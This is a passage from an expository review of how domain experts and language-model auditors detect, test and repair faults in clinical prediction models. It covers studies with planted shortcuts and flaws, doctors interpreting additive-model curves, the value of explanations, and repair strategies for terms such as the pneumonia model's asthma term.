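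Some companies collect expectations about a model before they build it. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking and healthcare. One data scientist in finance starts each project by asking clients to describe in their own words what drives the outcome and which inputs should matter. Hong and colleagues call the people who provide such checks "model breakers." They are subject experts, product managers and auditors who know how the model should behave but may know little about machine learning.

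Breakers help choose inputs and suggest test cases where the right behaviour is clear. They also comment on successive versions of a model, and one physician described feedback meetings every three weeks. A data scientist in healthcare said that discussions with other roles sometimes reveal inputs that are "not properly coded", the kind of fault that affected the coma scores. Another interviewee pays most attention to the fifth and sixth inputs in an importance ranking, because the top few are usually obvious.

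The interviews show how people validate models but not how many faults they miss. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so most of what the interviewees reported about subject experts is second-hand.

### Shortcuts that nobody had mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when readers of an explanation don't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in image classifiers by adding a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to images it had placed in other classes. They called the classifier faulty if more than 85 percent of those images switched to the class with the signal, and sound if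 fewer than 10 percent did for every signal tested.

In the user study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw a heatmap, the results of the concept test by Kim and colleagues, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

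| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants given no warning, each kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, so people became more cautious but did not reject the model. With the influential images, they were just as cautious about the sound model. A warning alone did not help. Among participants who had a warning, only the concept test lowered the faulty model's rating to 2, probably because it gives a score for a named signal, whereas the reader of a heatmap has to notice a bright patch and decide that it is irrelevant.

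Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps by computer, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the heatmaps of faulty models scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. For the blurred background, the scores were between 0.13 and 0.21. The heatmaps of sound models also highlighted the tag to some extent (0.46 to 0.61), so an inspector who suspects a tag could wrongly reject a model that ignores it. Software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments did little better, isolating the tag in only a quarter of the examples tested.

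An inspector can find a shortcut with a heatmap only by looking at an image that contains it. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered an unsuspected source tag this way, but the tag was common enough in their horse pictures that they were likely to come across it. Inspectors would be more likely to miss a rarer shortcut.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, gave a partial reply by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they built 100 faulty and 100 sound models that recognised simple shapes. They trained the classifier to tell faulty models from sound ones using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The table shows the range of the classifier's accuracy across three signals, where 0.5 is chance.

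| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

For the three-dimensional shapes, the fault was detectable from heatmaps at least 98 percent of the time, even when the image did not contain the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing obvious in these heatmaps that a person could have used to detect the fault, so a fault can be detectable from an explanation even when no human reader notices it.

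This does not mean the classifier could find an unknown fault, because it had learned from many models with the same planted signal, and a hospital has no such labelled collection.

### Reading a curve and deciding what to do with it

Doctors should find curves with medical labels easier to judge than heatmaps. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested this with twelve doctors at a German university hospital. The study's additive model predicted deaths in intensive care from 34 inputs, such as the average breathing rate over 48 hours. The doctors saw four curves and four pair grids from the model. Half of these plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

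After a ten-minute video, the doctors read values off each plot and judged three to five statements about it, such as whether 35 breaths a minute carries a lower risk than 30. They then decided whether to keep the plot in the model. They got 91 percent of the values and 83 percent of the statements right. Guessing would get half of the statements right, so someone who knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 83 percent. Yet when the doctors rated how sure they were that they understood a plot, the median answer was "certain". Specialists judged 89 percent of the statements correctly, and residents, who were still in training, 78 percent.

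The doctors hardly agreed on which plots to keep. Hegselmann and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. They had expected a low figure because the question left a lot of room for interpretation. Some doctors kept many plots and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only plots that matched their medical knowledge. If a hospital let one of these doctors edit the model, the result could be very different from the model another doctor would have produced.

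Some of the difficulty came from the plots. The doctors complained about risks that jumped after small changes in an input, grids for pairs of inputs that showed only a faint pattern, and odd values at the extremes. The researchers had left out the histograms and error bars for simplicity, so the doctors could not tell which bumps were based on only a few patients. Even the study's designers, who included medical specialists, found it hard to decide whether some plots contradicted medical knowledge.

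The model also used only some of the original benchmark's 714 inputs. With all of them, an additive model had an AUC of 0.872 instead of 0.850, but the complete set of plots would have included more than 250,000 pair grids.

### What helps people find a fault

The German doctors and the San Francisco clinicians judged models built on data from the same Boston hospital. The San Francisco clinicians estimated each group's risk of death, which has a correct value, so averaging their fifteen estimates cancels some of the individual errors. The German doctors decided whether to keep a curve, which depends on how much oddness a doctor will tolerate, and they had no common standard for that. It would probably be better to ask experts what they expect and decide what to do with the model later, using agreed criteria.

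Prior expectations helped in both successful cases, but they were not enough on their own. In the dog-breed study, people who knew about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty model only when they also had a score for a named signal. The clinicians likewise rated rules with named inputs, and they could object to a low death rate among coma patients because they knew what a coma is. The explanation must also be able to display the signal, as the difference between the tag and the blur shows.

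Knowing how the data were collected helps experts explain a problem after they notice it. The clinicians' ratings alone could not distinguish a coding fault from a mistake about urea, because both appeared as a wide gap between two rankings. The researchers could tell them apart because they asked the people who maintained the database and obtained records of which patients had a breathing tube. An outside physician who doesn't know the hospital's record-keeping can therefore notice a problem but may be unable to explain it.

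These comparisons are rough because the studies differ in participants, models and tasks. Only the effect of a warning comes from a randomised comparison within one study.

### Stories after the fact

People who don't know why a pattern exists often make up a reason. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 lay participants a model that predicted who would pass the US bar exam. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass, using no other information. It was right 93.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts that everyone will pass.

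One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw figures on its accuracy. A third saw all of this, plus three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's. All the extra information was true, but none of it showed which inputs the model used. The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other groups, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 43 percent noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other two.

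Nobody worked out the model's rule. One participant, a law student who knew more about the subject than most people, drew on that knowledge to call the model unfair for relying on test scores, grades and law-school rankings, which are imperfect predictors, but the model did not use those inputs.

The participants were not experts, and Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the measures that would have exposed the model. Displays that reveal a bias can work much better. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compares five explanation tools in studies with non-experts. The better people understood a display, the more bias they saw in a biased model and the less they trusted it. But people can take in only so much detail. In the pilot for *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants said they understood a chart showing a model's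 overall bias and how much each input contributed to it, but they struggled with further detail in a pop-up.

Subject experts have more knowledge than lay people from which to build such stories. A physician could easily attribute the false jump in the blood-pressure simulation by Chang and colleagues to a treatment threshold, but the simulation contained no treatments. Data scientists have a similar weakness. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, they often misused explanation tools and trusted the results too much.

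Experts can also reject a pattern that is real. If the San Francisco clinicians had been free to delete rules, they might have deleted those that correctly linked high urea to death. Experts who tend to make this error should be less suspicious of odd patterns, which is the opposite of the advice for those who accept them too quickly. Someone therefore has to measure which error an expert tends to make before advising them.

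One way to test whether experts use the content of an explanation is to show them explanations that are known to be wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test on ten cases. The researchers shuffled the inputs and their contributions to the recommended dose, and experts checked that none of the results happened to be medically plausible. Clinicians then chose doses with these explanations, without knowing that they were false. If clinicians are as confident with a shuffled explanation as with a correct one, they are probably not using its content. Someone inspecting a whole model could mix a few invented curves with the real ones and count how many of the invented ones the expert objects to and how many the expert explains.

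### What an explanation is worth

The cost of both kinds of error depends on the decision. Guo and colleagues score each action a in each possible state of the world s with a utility u(a, s). The value of a piece of information v is the improvement in the best achievable average score:

value = E_v[ max_a E[u(a, s) | v] ] − max_a E[u(a, s)]

The first term is the average score of an ideal agent who sees v and then picks the best action. The second is the score of the best action chosen without v.

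Suppose, for illustration, that one in five models offered to a hospital has a serious fault. Using a sound model is worth 1, using a faulty one costs 3, and declining a model is worth 0. Without inspection, the hospital should use every model, for an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If it inspects each model and declines those to which its expert objects, the results are:

| Expert | Average score | Value of inspection |
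|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of faulty models, objects to 10% of sound ones | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Notices the same faults but explains half of them away | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Catches 60% of faulty models, objects to 40% of sound ones | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Makes no mistakes | 0.80 | 0.60 |

An expert who catches most of the faults can be almost useless to a hospital if they also object to many sound models. A study that plants a fault in every model cannot detect this problem, so Adebayo and colleagues were right to include sound models.

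Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal agent who already has a case's inputs and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it contains no new information. Explanations can only help people who fail to use everything in front of them. The researchers therefore recommend three measurements:

1. How much an ideal agent could gain from all the recorded information.
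2. How much of that gain people's own decisions already capture.
3. How much people's decisions improve in an experiment that assigns explanations at random.

They applied this to two earlier studies of people making decisions with AI help. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Showing them heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar examples raised it by 8. Heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. In the other study, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of those explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already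 captured, which the researchers could have found out before running the experiment.

Other studies have had similar results. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations brought no significant improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews the evidence from medical imaging and rates only eight studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. These studies mostly concern decisions about single cases, so they don't show that explanations are equally unhelpful for validating a whole model.

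Validation also differs because the expert may know things that no record contains. Guo and colleagues suggest testing for such private knowledge by checking whether an ideal agent scores higher with people's unaided decisions and the recorded inputs than with the inputs alone. The result can depend on the data used. In the intensive-care experiment, the clinicians' ratings improved the model on the rebuilt and later records but not on the original ones. A hospital that ran the test on a random split of its old records would have concluded that its clinicians' ratings added no information.

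## Language models as readers of prediction models

The clinicians in San Francisco each took about 41 minutes to rate 126 rules, and many models have far more terms. Language models have learned from much of the medical literature and can process hundreds of curves, so they might do part of this work. Researchers first gave them the curves of transparent models and later had them query black-box models.

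### Reading the curves of an additive model

Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, gave the pneumonia model to GPT-4. They wrote each curve as a list of intervals and values, such as 0.29 log-odds for ages 81.5 to 85.5. The whole model was 43,592 tokens (word fragments) long, more than GPT-4 could process at once, but the longest curve was only 2,345. GPT-4 therefore summarised each curve separately and combined the summaries, which works because each term in an additive model contributes separately to the prediction.

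When the researchers asked for surprises, GPT-4 picked out the drop in risk above a creatinine level of 5 and suggested it could be due to too few patients with such levels or to more aggressive care. It also pointed out negative albumin values, which are impossible. But it described the fall in risk with rising blood pressure as surprising, although low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients. Its list of the most surprising inputs did not include asthma. The researchers proposed that language models could also suggest repairs, but they did not test whether the surprising patterns would hold in new patients.

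They also found that a language model can report surprising effects without being given a prediction model to read. GPT-3.5, an older model, listed five such effects in pneumonia patients, with ratings and explanations. One was that smokers die less often. GPT-4 replied to the same request that it had no curves to interpret. The pneumonia records have never been public, but papers about them have, so a language model could repeat what those papers reported.

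One way to test for this is to change the curves. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 then reported that being male raised the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. It also read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. Bordt and colleagues treat its answers as hypotheses for human experts to verify.

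Newer language models still benefit from such curves. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in tables of data, including one kind that imitated the asthma effect, and asked six language models to find them by writing code. The models correctly answered 83.8 percent of questions about faulty data, but only 41.9 percent of questions about how inputs affect the outcome. The second figure rose to 68.0 percent when the models also received summary statistics and the curves of a fitted additive model, which saved them from searching through many possible analyses. The questions gave the models at least a hint of what to look for, but a hospital inspecting an unfamiliar model has no such hint.

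### An audit with planted flaws

In 2023, Lengerich and colleagues doubted that the language models of the time could explain a black box directly. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether a current language model can. Liu and Yang used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The 25 inputs describe each patient on entry. The two outcomes are death within six months, and death or dependency on others at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, a set of boosted trees and a neural network on patients who entered by March 1995. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79 on later patients.

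Each clean model f then got three flawed copies. A flaw is an amount δ added to the log-odds, so a flawed model computes f(x) + δ(x). There were three kinds:

1. An under-predicted subgroup: δ = −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision. This divides their predicted odds by about 2.7.
2. A reversed risk factor: δ = −2 · (f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with the factor at a reference value, such as alert instead of drowsy. If drowsiness used to add 0.8 to the log-odds, it now subtracts 0.8.
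3. An implausible step: δ = +1 or −1 above an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could run calculations and request a prediction for any patient it made up, but it had no access to the models' inner workings or to patient records. The prompt asked for problems of these three kinds but did not mention that flaws had been planted. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions that typically took about 16 minutes. Liu and Yang fixed the main scoring rules before the first session, and a program applied them.

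GPT-6 Astra wrote an accurate surrogate to describe each model. The average R² was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for the additive surrogates an analyst would fit. But GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in at a glance, while the additive surrogates had a median of 42.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of 24 flawed models three times. It found the planted flaw all three times in 23 of the models and missed it all three times in the other. The missed flaw was the smallest of the reversals, in which a factor that had added 0.29 to the log-odds now subtracted 0.29. In the other reversals, the original effect was between 0.44 and 1.75.

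It also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang had decided to count a reported step or subgroup only if the model's average behaviour departed by at least 0.25 log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.28. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60 percent) failed the preset rules. In 412 of these, the model did what the report described, but by less than the threshold. Nearly all of the 412 were steps in tree-based models, whose curves are always made of steps, and their median size was 0.15 log-odds. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5 percent of patients but not on average. The program could not find what the remaining 164 reports (15 percent of those it could check) described in the model.

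An unchecked list would be a bad basis for accepting or declining models, because GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. In the earlier example, where one model in five is faulty, a hospital that declined every model with a reported problem would score at most 0.1 on average, compared with 0.2 if it accepted every model. Checking the first problem on each list would work better. That problem was the planted flaw in 68 of the 72 audits of flawed models, and it passed the check in only 6 of the 24 audits of clean models. If the hospital declined a model only when the first problem passed the check, it would score about 0.57, at least with flaws this large.

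### Unexpected relationships in later patients

GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the clean models that medical knowledge would not predict. Liu and Yang tested each one on patients who entered the trial later. They added it to a regression with all 25 inputs and counted it as holding if the effect had the stated direction and its 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero. For comparison, they tested relationships from a regression scan, a program that picks the strongest patterns in the training data, and random pairs of inputs.

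| Source | Held in later patients | Held, among those that first passed the same test on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The scan had an advantage in the first comparison because its shorter list contained only its best candidates. When both lists were limited to relationships that passed the test on the training data, they did about equally well. Several of GPT-6 Astra's relationships were duplicates from different models. Without the duplicates, 19 of its relationships held, and the scan had also found 16 of these. GPT-6 Astra's estimates of which relationships would hold were only weakly predictive, with an AUC of 0.66.

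We may learn little about strokes even from an auditor's very accurate description of a model. A flexible model learns some of the noise in its training data, and a faithful description includes that noise. Even the relationships that held are only associations, and a confounder present in both periods of the trial could produce them.

### What the planted flaws leave out

Liu and Yang also wrote a script, with no language model, to look for the three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. The comparison favors the script, because Liu and Yang knew what they had planted and gave it a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. But the prompt also told GPT-6 Astra the kinds of flaw. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a language model finds when nobody knows what kind of flaw to expect, which is when a hospital would have most reason to prefer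 one to a script.

None of the flaws was an unobserved confounder, the first item on Shen and colleagues' list. Liu and Yang added each flaw to a finished model, so the flaw contradicted the patients' records. A confounder affects the records themselves, so the term it produces fits them well. More queries would not help detect it, as the example of the two worlds with the same asthma term shows.

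A language model could still suggest which confounders might be missing. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, described four published medical studies to four language models and asked each for three unmeasured confounders. The suggestions were biologically and epidemiologically plausible, but there was no known answer to compare them with. GPT-3.5 also gave plausible explanations for the surprises it invented, so such a suggestion is only a reason to look for data.

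### Queries or weights

GPT-6 Astra did not see the stroke models' weights (the numbers a network multiplies its inputs by), but this probably made little difference. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had earlier trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, and planted a known relationship in most of them. When GPT-6 Astra had the weights but could not run calculations, it found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found an interaction between two inputs in only one run of three. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did just as well when it could only query predictions.

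One of the simulated networks had learned from biased records. Liu and Yang had lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home and nobody reports the deaths. With the calculator, GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all six runs. The scoring measured whether the auditor found who was affected and by how much, but not whether it could work out why. Three networks trained on resamples of the same patients also agreed on interactions that came from noise and did not exist in the simulation, so agreement among models is weak evidence that a pattern is real.

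Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, the weights of small networks but no tools. The networks classified radiotherapy requests by whether they needed a physicist's attention, and were supposed to follow four written rules. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It was much less reliable with sound networks, clearing only two of five without a demand for a final answer. It also missed an unintended fault in four early networks, which failed to escalate about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing body structure.

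Running the networks on about 400,000 requests and comparing their decisions with the rules exposed every planted flaw in under a second. This method is better when someone can write down the correct decision for every case, but nobody can write down the correct risk of death for every stroke patient.

If queries are enough, a hospital or regulator could audit a vendor's model without access to its weights. But queries can miss a fault that appears only under narrow conditions. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks to ignore the rule about missing structures when the tumour region measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Claude Opus 5.5 found this fault in one network by reading its weights and in another by sending test queries.

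### Dividing the work

The evidence supports having a language model propose problems with a prediction model and a program check them before a person reads the list. The program can measure whether the prediction model behaves as described, to what extent, and for how many patients. It doesn't need outcome data to do this. A claim about patients rather than the prediction model also has to pass a test on patients' records. If a hospital already knows which kinds of fault it is worried about, it should also run a script that looks for them.

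Before the audit, somebody with medical knowledge has to decide how large an effect must be to matter. A threshold of 0.25, for example, would discard a step as large as the pneumonia model's asthma term, about −0.2. Experts should also write down what they expect before they see the machine's list, as the San Francisco clinicians did before anyone compared their ratings with the death rates. A hospital could plant a few small flaws in copies of its own model to learn what its auditor misses. None of these audits measured how clinicians use such a list, so it is unknown how much time it would save them or how often it would mislead them.

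The expert has to work out the cause. A report that the pneumonia model scores asthma as protective would probably pass both checks, but a physician would still have to find out why.

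## From a finding to a decision about the model

An expert who objects to part of a risk model can ask for more tests, have the developers repair the model, restrict its use, or reject it. Restricting its use requires the least evidence. Suppose a hospital wants to use the pneumonia score to identify patients who can safely go home. If a physician doubts the negative asthma term, the hospital can have a doctor assess every asthmatic without the score. It doesn't need to know whether better care, milder cases or bad records produced the term. To repair the model, the developers would have to replace the term's value, and the right value depends on the cause.

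Rejecting a model makes sense when one fault suggests others that nobody can find. The pneumonia project gave up its neural networks because its researchers feared such hidden faults. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to decide in advance what they will do if the evidence for a model fails. An institution might permit a narrower use, collect more evidence, withdraw its claim about what the model shows, or reconsider decisions it has already made. For example, a hospital that discovers the asthma problem after a year of use also has to find the asthmatics it sent home. Mukundan and colleagues also warn against averaging a model's strengths and weaknesses into one risk score,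 because strong evidence on one point can then hide a serious weakness on another.

### Turning a suspicion into evidence

The most direct check is to recover the missing variable. Staff can go through the charts of a few hundred patients and note what the database left out, such as how severe the pneumonia was on arrival and how soon treatment began. Each suspected cause predicts a different result:

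- If hospitals admitted asthmatics with milder cases, the difference in death rates should disappear when an analyst compares severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild.
- If asthmatics survived because they got help sooner, the difference should shrink among patients who waited equally long.
- If clerks entered "no asthma" for patients too ill to give a history, older medical records should show asthmatics among them.

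This check fails if every asthmatic went to intensive care, because the charts then contain no comparison group. Mukundan and colleagues point out that collecting more personal data needs its own justification.

Testing at another hospital, or on patients from another period, helps only if the suspected cause is different there. A hospital that treats asthmatics on ordinary wards would be informative, but one that also sends them straight to intensive care would probably reproduce the negative term. The new hospital also needs enough patients. With 200 asthmatics and 200 other patients, and death rates of 10 and 12 percent respectively, the 95 percent confidence interval for the asthma term would run from about −0.83 to +0.42. A sample of that size could easily show no effect, or the opposite one, by chance.

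Shen and colleagues recommend testing on several independent datasets with enough hard cases. They want developers to report results separately for easy and hard cases, and for cases similar and dissimilar to the training data. Otherwise, many easy cases can hide poor results on the patients the expert worries about.

A randomised trial can show that using a model improves outcomes even if nobody fully understands how the model works. But Mukundan and colleagues describe several limits to this evidence. The trial tests the combination of model, clinicians and workflow, so the benefit may depend on clinicians correcting the model's errors. It covers only the outcome the researchers chose to measure. And an average benefit may not apply to another population or to a particular patient.

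Suppose that in a very large trial, a score prevents 600 deaths among patients without asthma and causes 200 among asthmatics. The trial's overall result will be 400 lives saved, although excluding asthmatics from the score would have saved 600. If an expert has already objected to the asthma term, the researchers can plan to count deaths among asthmatics separately. They still could not ethically send asthmatics home at random to measure the danger directly because, as Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get unbiased data.

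### Repairing a curve

The simplest repair is to set a term to zero. In the additive models of Caruana and colleagues, each curve averages zero over the training patients, and a separate baseline accounts for the overall risk. If one patient in ten has asthma and the term lowers their log-odds by 0.2 relative to other patients, the model adds −0.18 for asthmatics and +0.02 for everyone else. Replacing both numbers with 0 raises the predicted odds of death for asthmatics by about 20 percent and leaves the average score unchanged. If the model also has pair terms, the developer has to check every grid that includes asthma, because part of the effect may be there.

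Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as harmless, which may also be wrong. Caruana and colleagues also suggest redrawing the term so that asthma raises the risk, but someone has to decide by how much. Suppose outside evidence puts the death rate of asthmatics at home between 15 and 40 percent, compared with 12 percent for other patients. The term could then be anywhere from +0.3 to +1.6. The developer should record where the chosen number came from and check whether the hospital would make the same decisions at both ends of the range.

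An expert who believes that risk should never fall as an input rises can have the developer remove any drops from the curve. One way is to go through the values from left to right and, wherever a value is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average, weighted by the number of patients. The developer repeats this until no drops are left. The table applies this method to the earlier creatinine example, in which doctors give everyone above 4 a treatment that halves the risk. Each column has the same number of patients.

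| Creatinine level | 2 | 3 | Just below 4 | Just above 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 10% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk in the records | 10% | 15% | 20% | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Risk after forcing the curve to rise | 10% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 15% |

The new curve is still wrong for deciding whom to treat, even though it looks medically sensible. It gives a patient with a level of 6 half the risk they would face without treatment. It also now underestimates the risk for patients just below 4, for whom the records were right. The repair has also removed the drop that would have made the next expert suspicious. Forcing a curve to rise is safer when the drop is probably noise, like the fall in risk after age 100 in the pneumonia model.

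Collecting the missing variable can fix the problem as well as check for it. If the hospital can measure severity when a patient arrives, the developer can add it as an input and refit the model. Intensive care is harder to use as an input, because nobody knows when deciding on admission whether the patient will receive it. The hospital could enter "no intensive care" for everyone to estimate each patient's risk at home, but this works only if the training data include similar patients who did not receive it.

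A neural network has no asthma curve to redraw, so Caruana and colleagues list three other repairs: remove the asthma input, retrain without the asthmatic patients, or relabel every asthmatic in the training data as having died. Relabelling would get asthmatics admitted, but the researchers note that it confuses care with death, so the network's output for an asthmatic would no longer be a probability of dying.

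### Dropping an input can move its effect

When a developer removes an input and retrains the model, correlated inputs can take over its effect, so this repair can be less thorough than it looks. Suppose the data contain 1,000 asthmatics, of whom 10 percent die, and 9,000 other patients, of whom 12 percent die. Wheezing has no effect of its own, but 80 percent of the asthmatics wheeze and only 10 percent of the others do. A model that includes both inputs gives asthma a term of −0.2 and wheezing a term of zero. If the developer drops asthma and retrains the model, wheezing gets a term of −0.09.

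When asthma is removed from the model, a feature that tracks it more closely takes over more of its effect. If 95 percent of asthmatics and 1 percent of other patients have an inhaler prescription recorded in the data, the prescription gets a term of −0.18 when it replaces asthma, which is nine tenths of the original effect. The model still scores most asthmatics as safer than other patients, and it now does the same for people without asthma who have an inhaler prescription. Checking only that asthma is gone would miss this problem.

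It is safer to keep asthma in the model during fitting and set its term to zero afterwards. The wheezing term then stays at zero, because the asthma term absorbed the effect. Removing the asthmatic patients from the data, rather than removing the asthma input, also works in this example, since wheezing has no effect among the remaining patients. But the model then has no data on asthmatics, so they are outside its limits of applicability.

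Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs changes the curves of the other inputs. After any refit, the expert therefore has to recheck those curves, especially for inputs correlated with the problematic one.

### A correct repair can lower the test score

Developers usually judge a change to a model by its score on test data. This can mislead them if the test patients received the same care as the training patients. In the earlier example where asthma is dangerous, 10 percent of asthmatics die with intensive care and 30 percent without it. The original model predicts a 10 percent risk of death for each asthmatic, and the repaired model predicts 30 percent. The table shows the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. Lower is better.

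| Asthmatics in the test data | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| All received intensive care | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| All stayed at home | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The repaired model is better for deciding whom to send home, but all the asthmatics in the hospital's test data received intensive care. A developer who keeps whichever model scores better on those data will undo the repair.

A lower score does not show that the repair was right. If asthma is harmless and 10 percent of asthmatics would die at home too, the repaired model is worse in both settings, yet its score on the hospital's data is still 0.13. To test the repair, the hospital needs data in which the suspected link is weaker or absent, such as records of outpatients or of a hospital with a different policy. For example, dropping the rules that the San Francisco clinicians disputed made the model less accurate on the old records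 but more accurate on later patients.

The old test data are still useful for checking predictions for patients whom the repair should not affect. If a developer changes only the asthma term, the predictions for patients without asthma should hardly change. If the model scores worse on them, the developer has probably made a mistake.

### Readable models or rigorous tests

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's validation should rest on explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the black box. In her view, readers cannot trust a surrogate that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time,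 because it is wrong in one case out of ten. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam recommended rigorous validation on data from inside and outside the developer's institution, and cautioned against requiring clinical models to be explainable. They were mainly concerned with decisions about individual patients. A heatmap, for example, may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model found there, and a doctor may assume that the model found what the doctor would have looked for.

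Both sides distrust explanations added to a black box afterwards. Rudin's supporters can reply that criticism of heatmaps doesn't apply to a model that is a short sum of terms, and that tests can't distinguish between two models that make the same predictions on all available data. Supporters of testing can reply that few readable models exist for images, and that even an exact curve doesn't show why the pattern is there. A hospital mainly wants to know whether patients do better, which a trial measures directly.

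Later evidence supports Rudin's view of accuracy for tabular data. Readable models predicted about as well as black boxes on both the pneumonia and the stroke data. But Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, acknowledge that nobody knows how to build readable versions of many modern models, such as language models. The only tools available for these models are often explanations added afterwards, which studies have found to be unreliable and sensitive to arbitrary choices.

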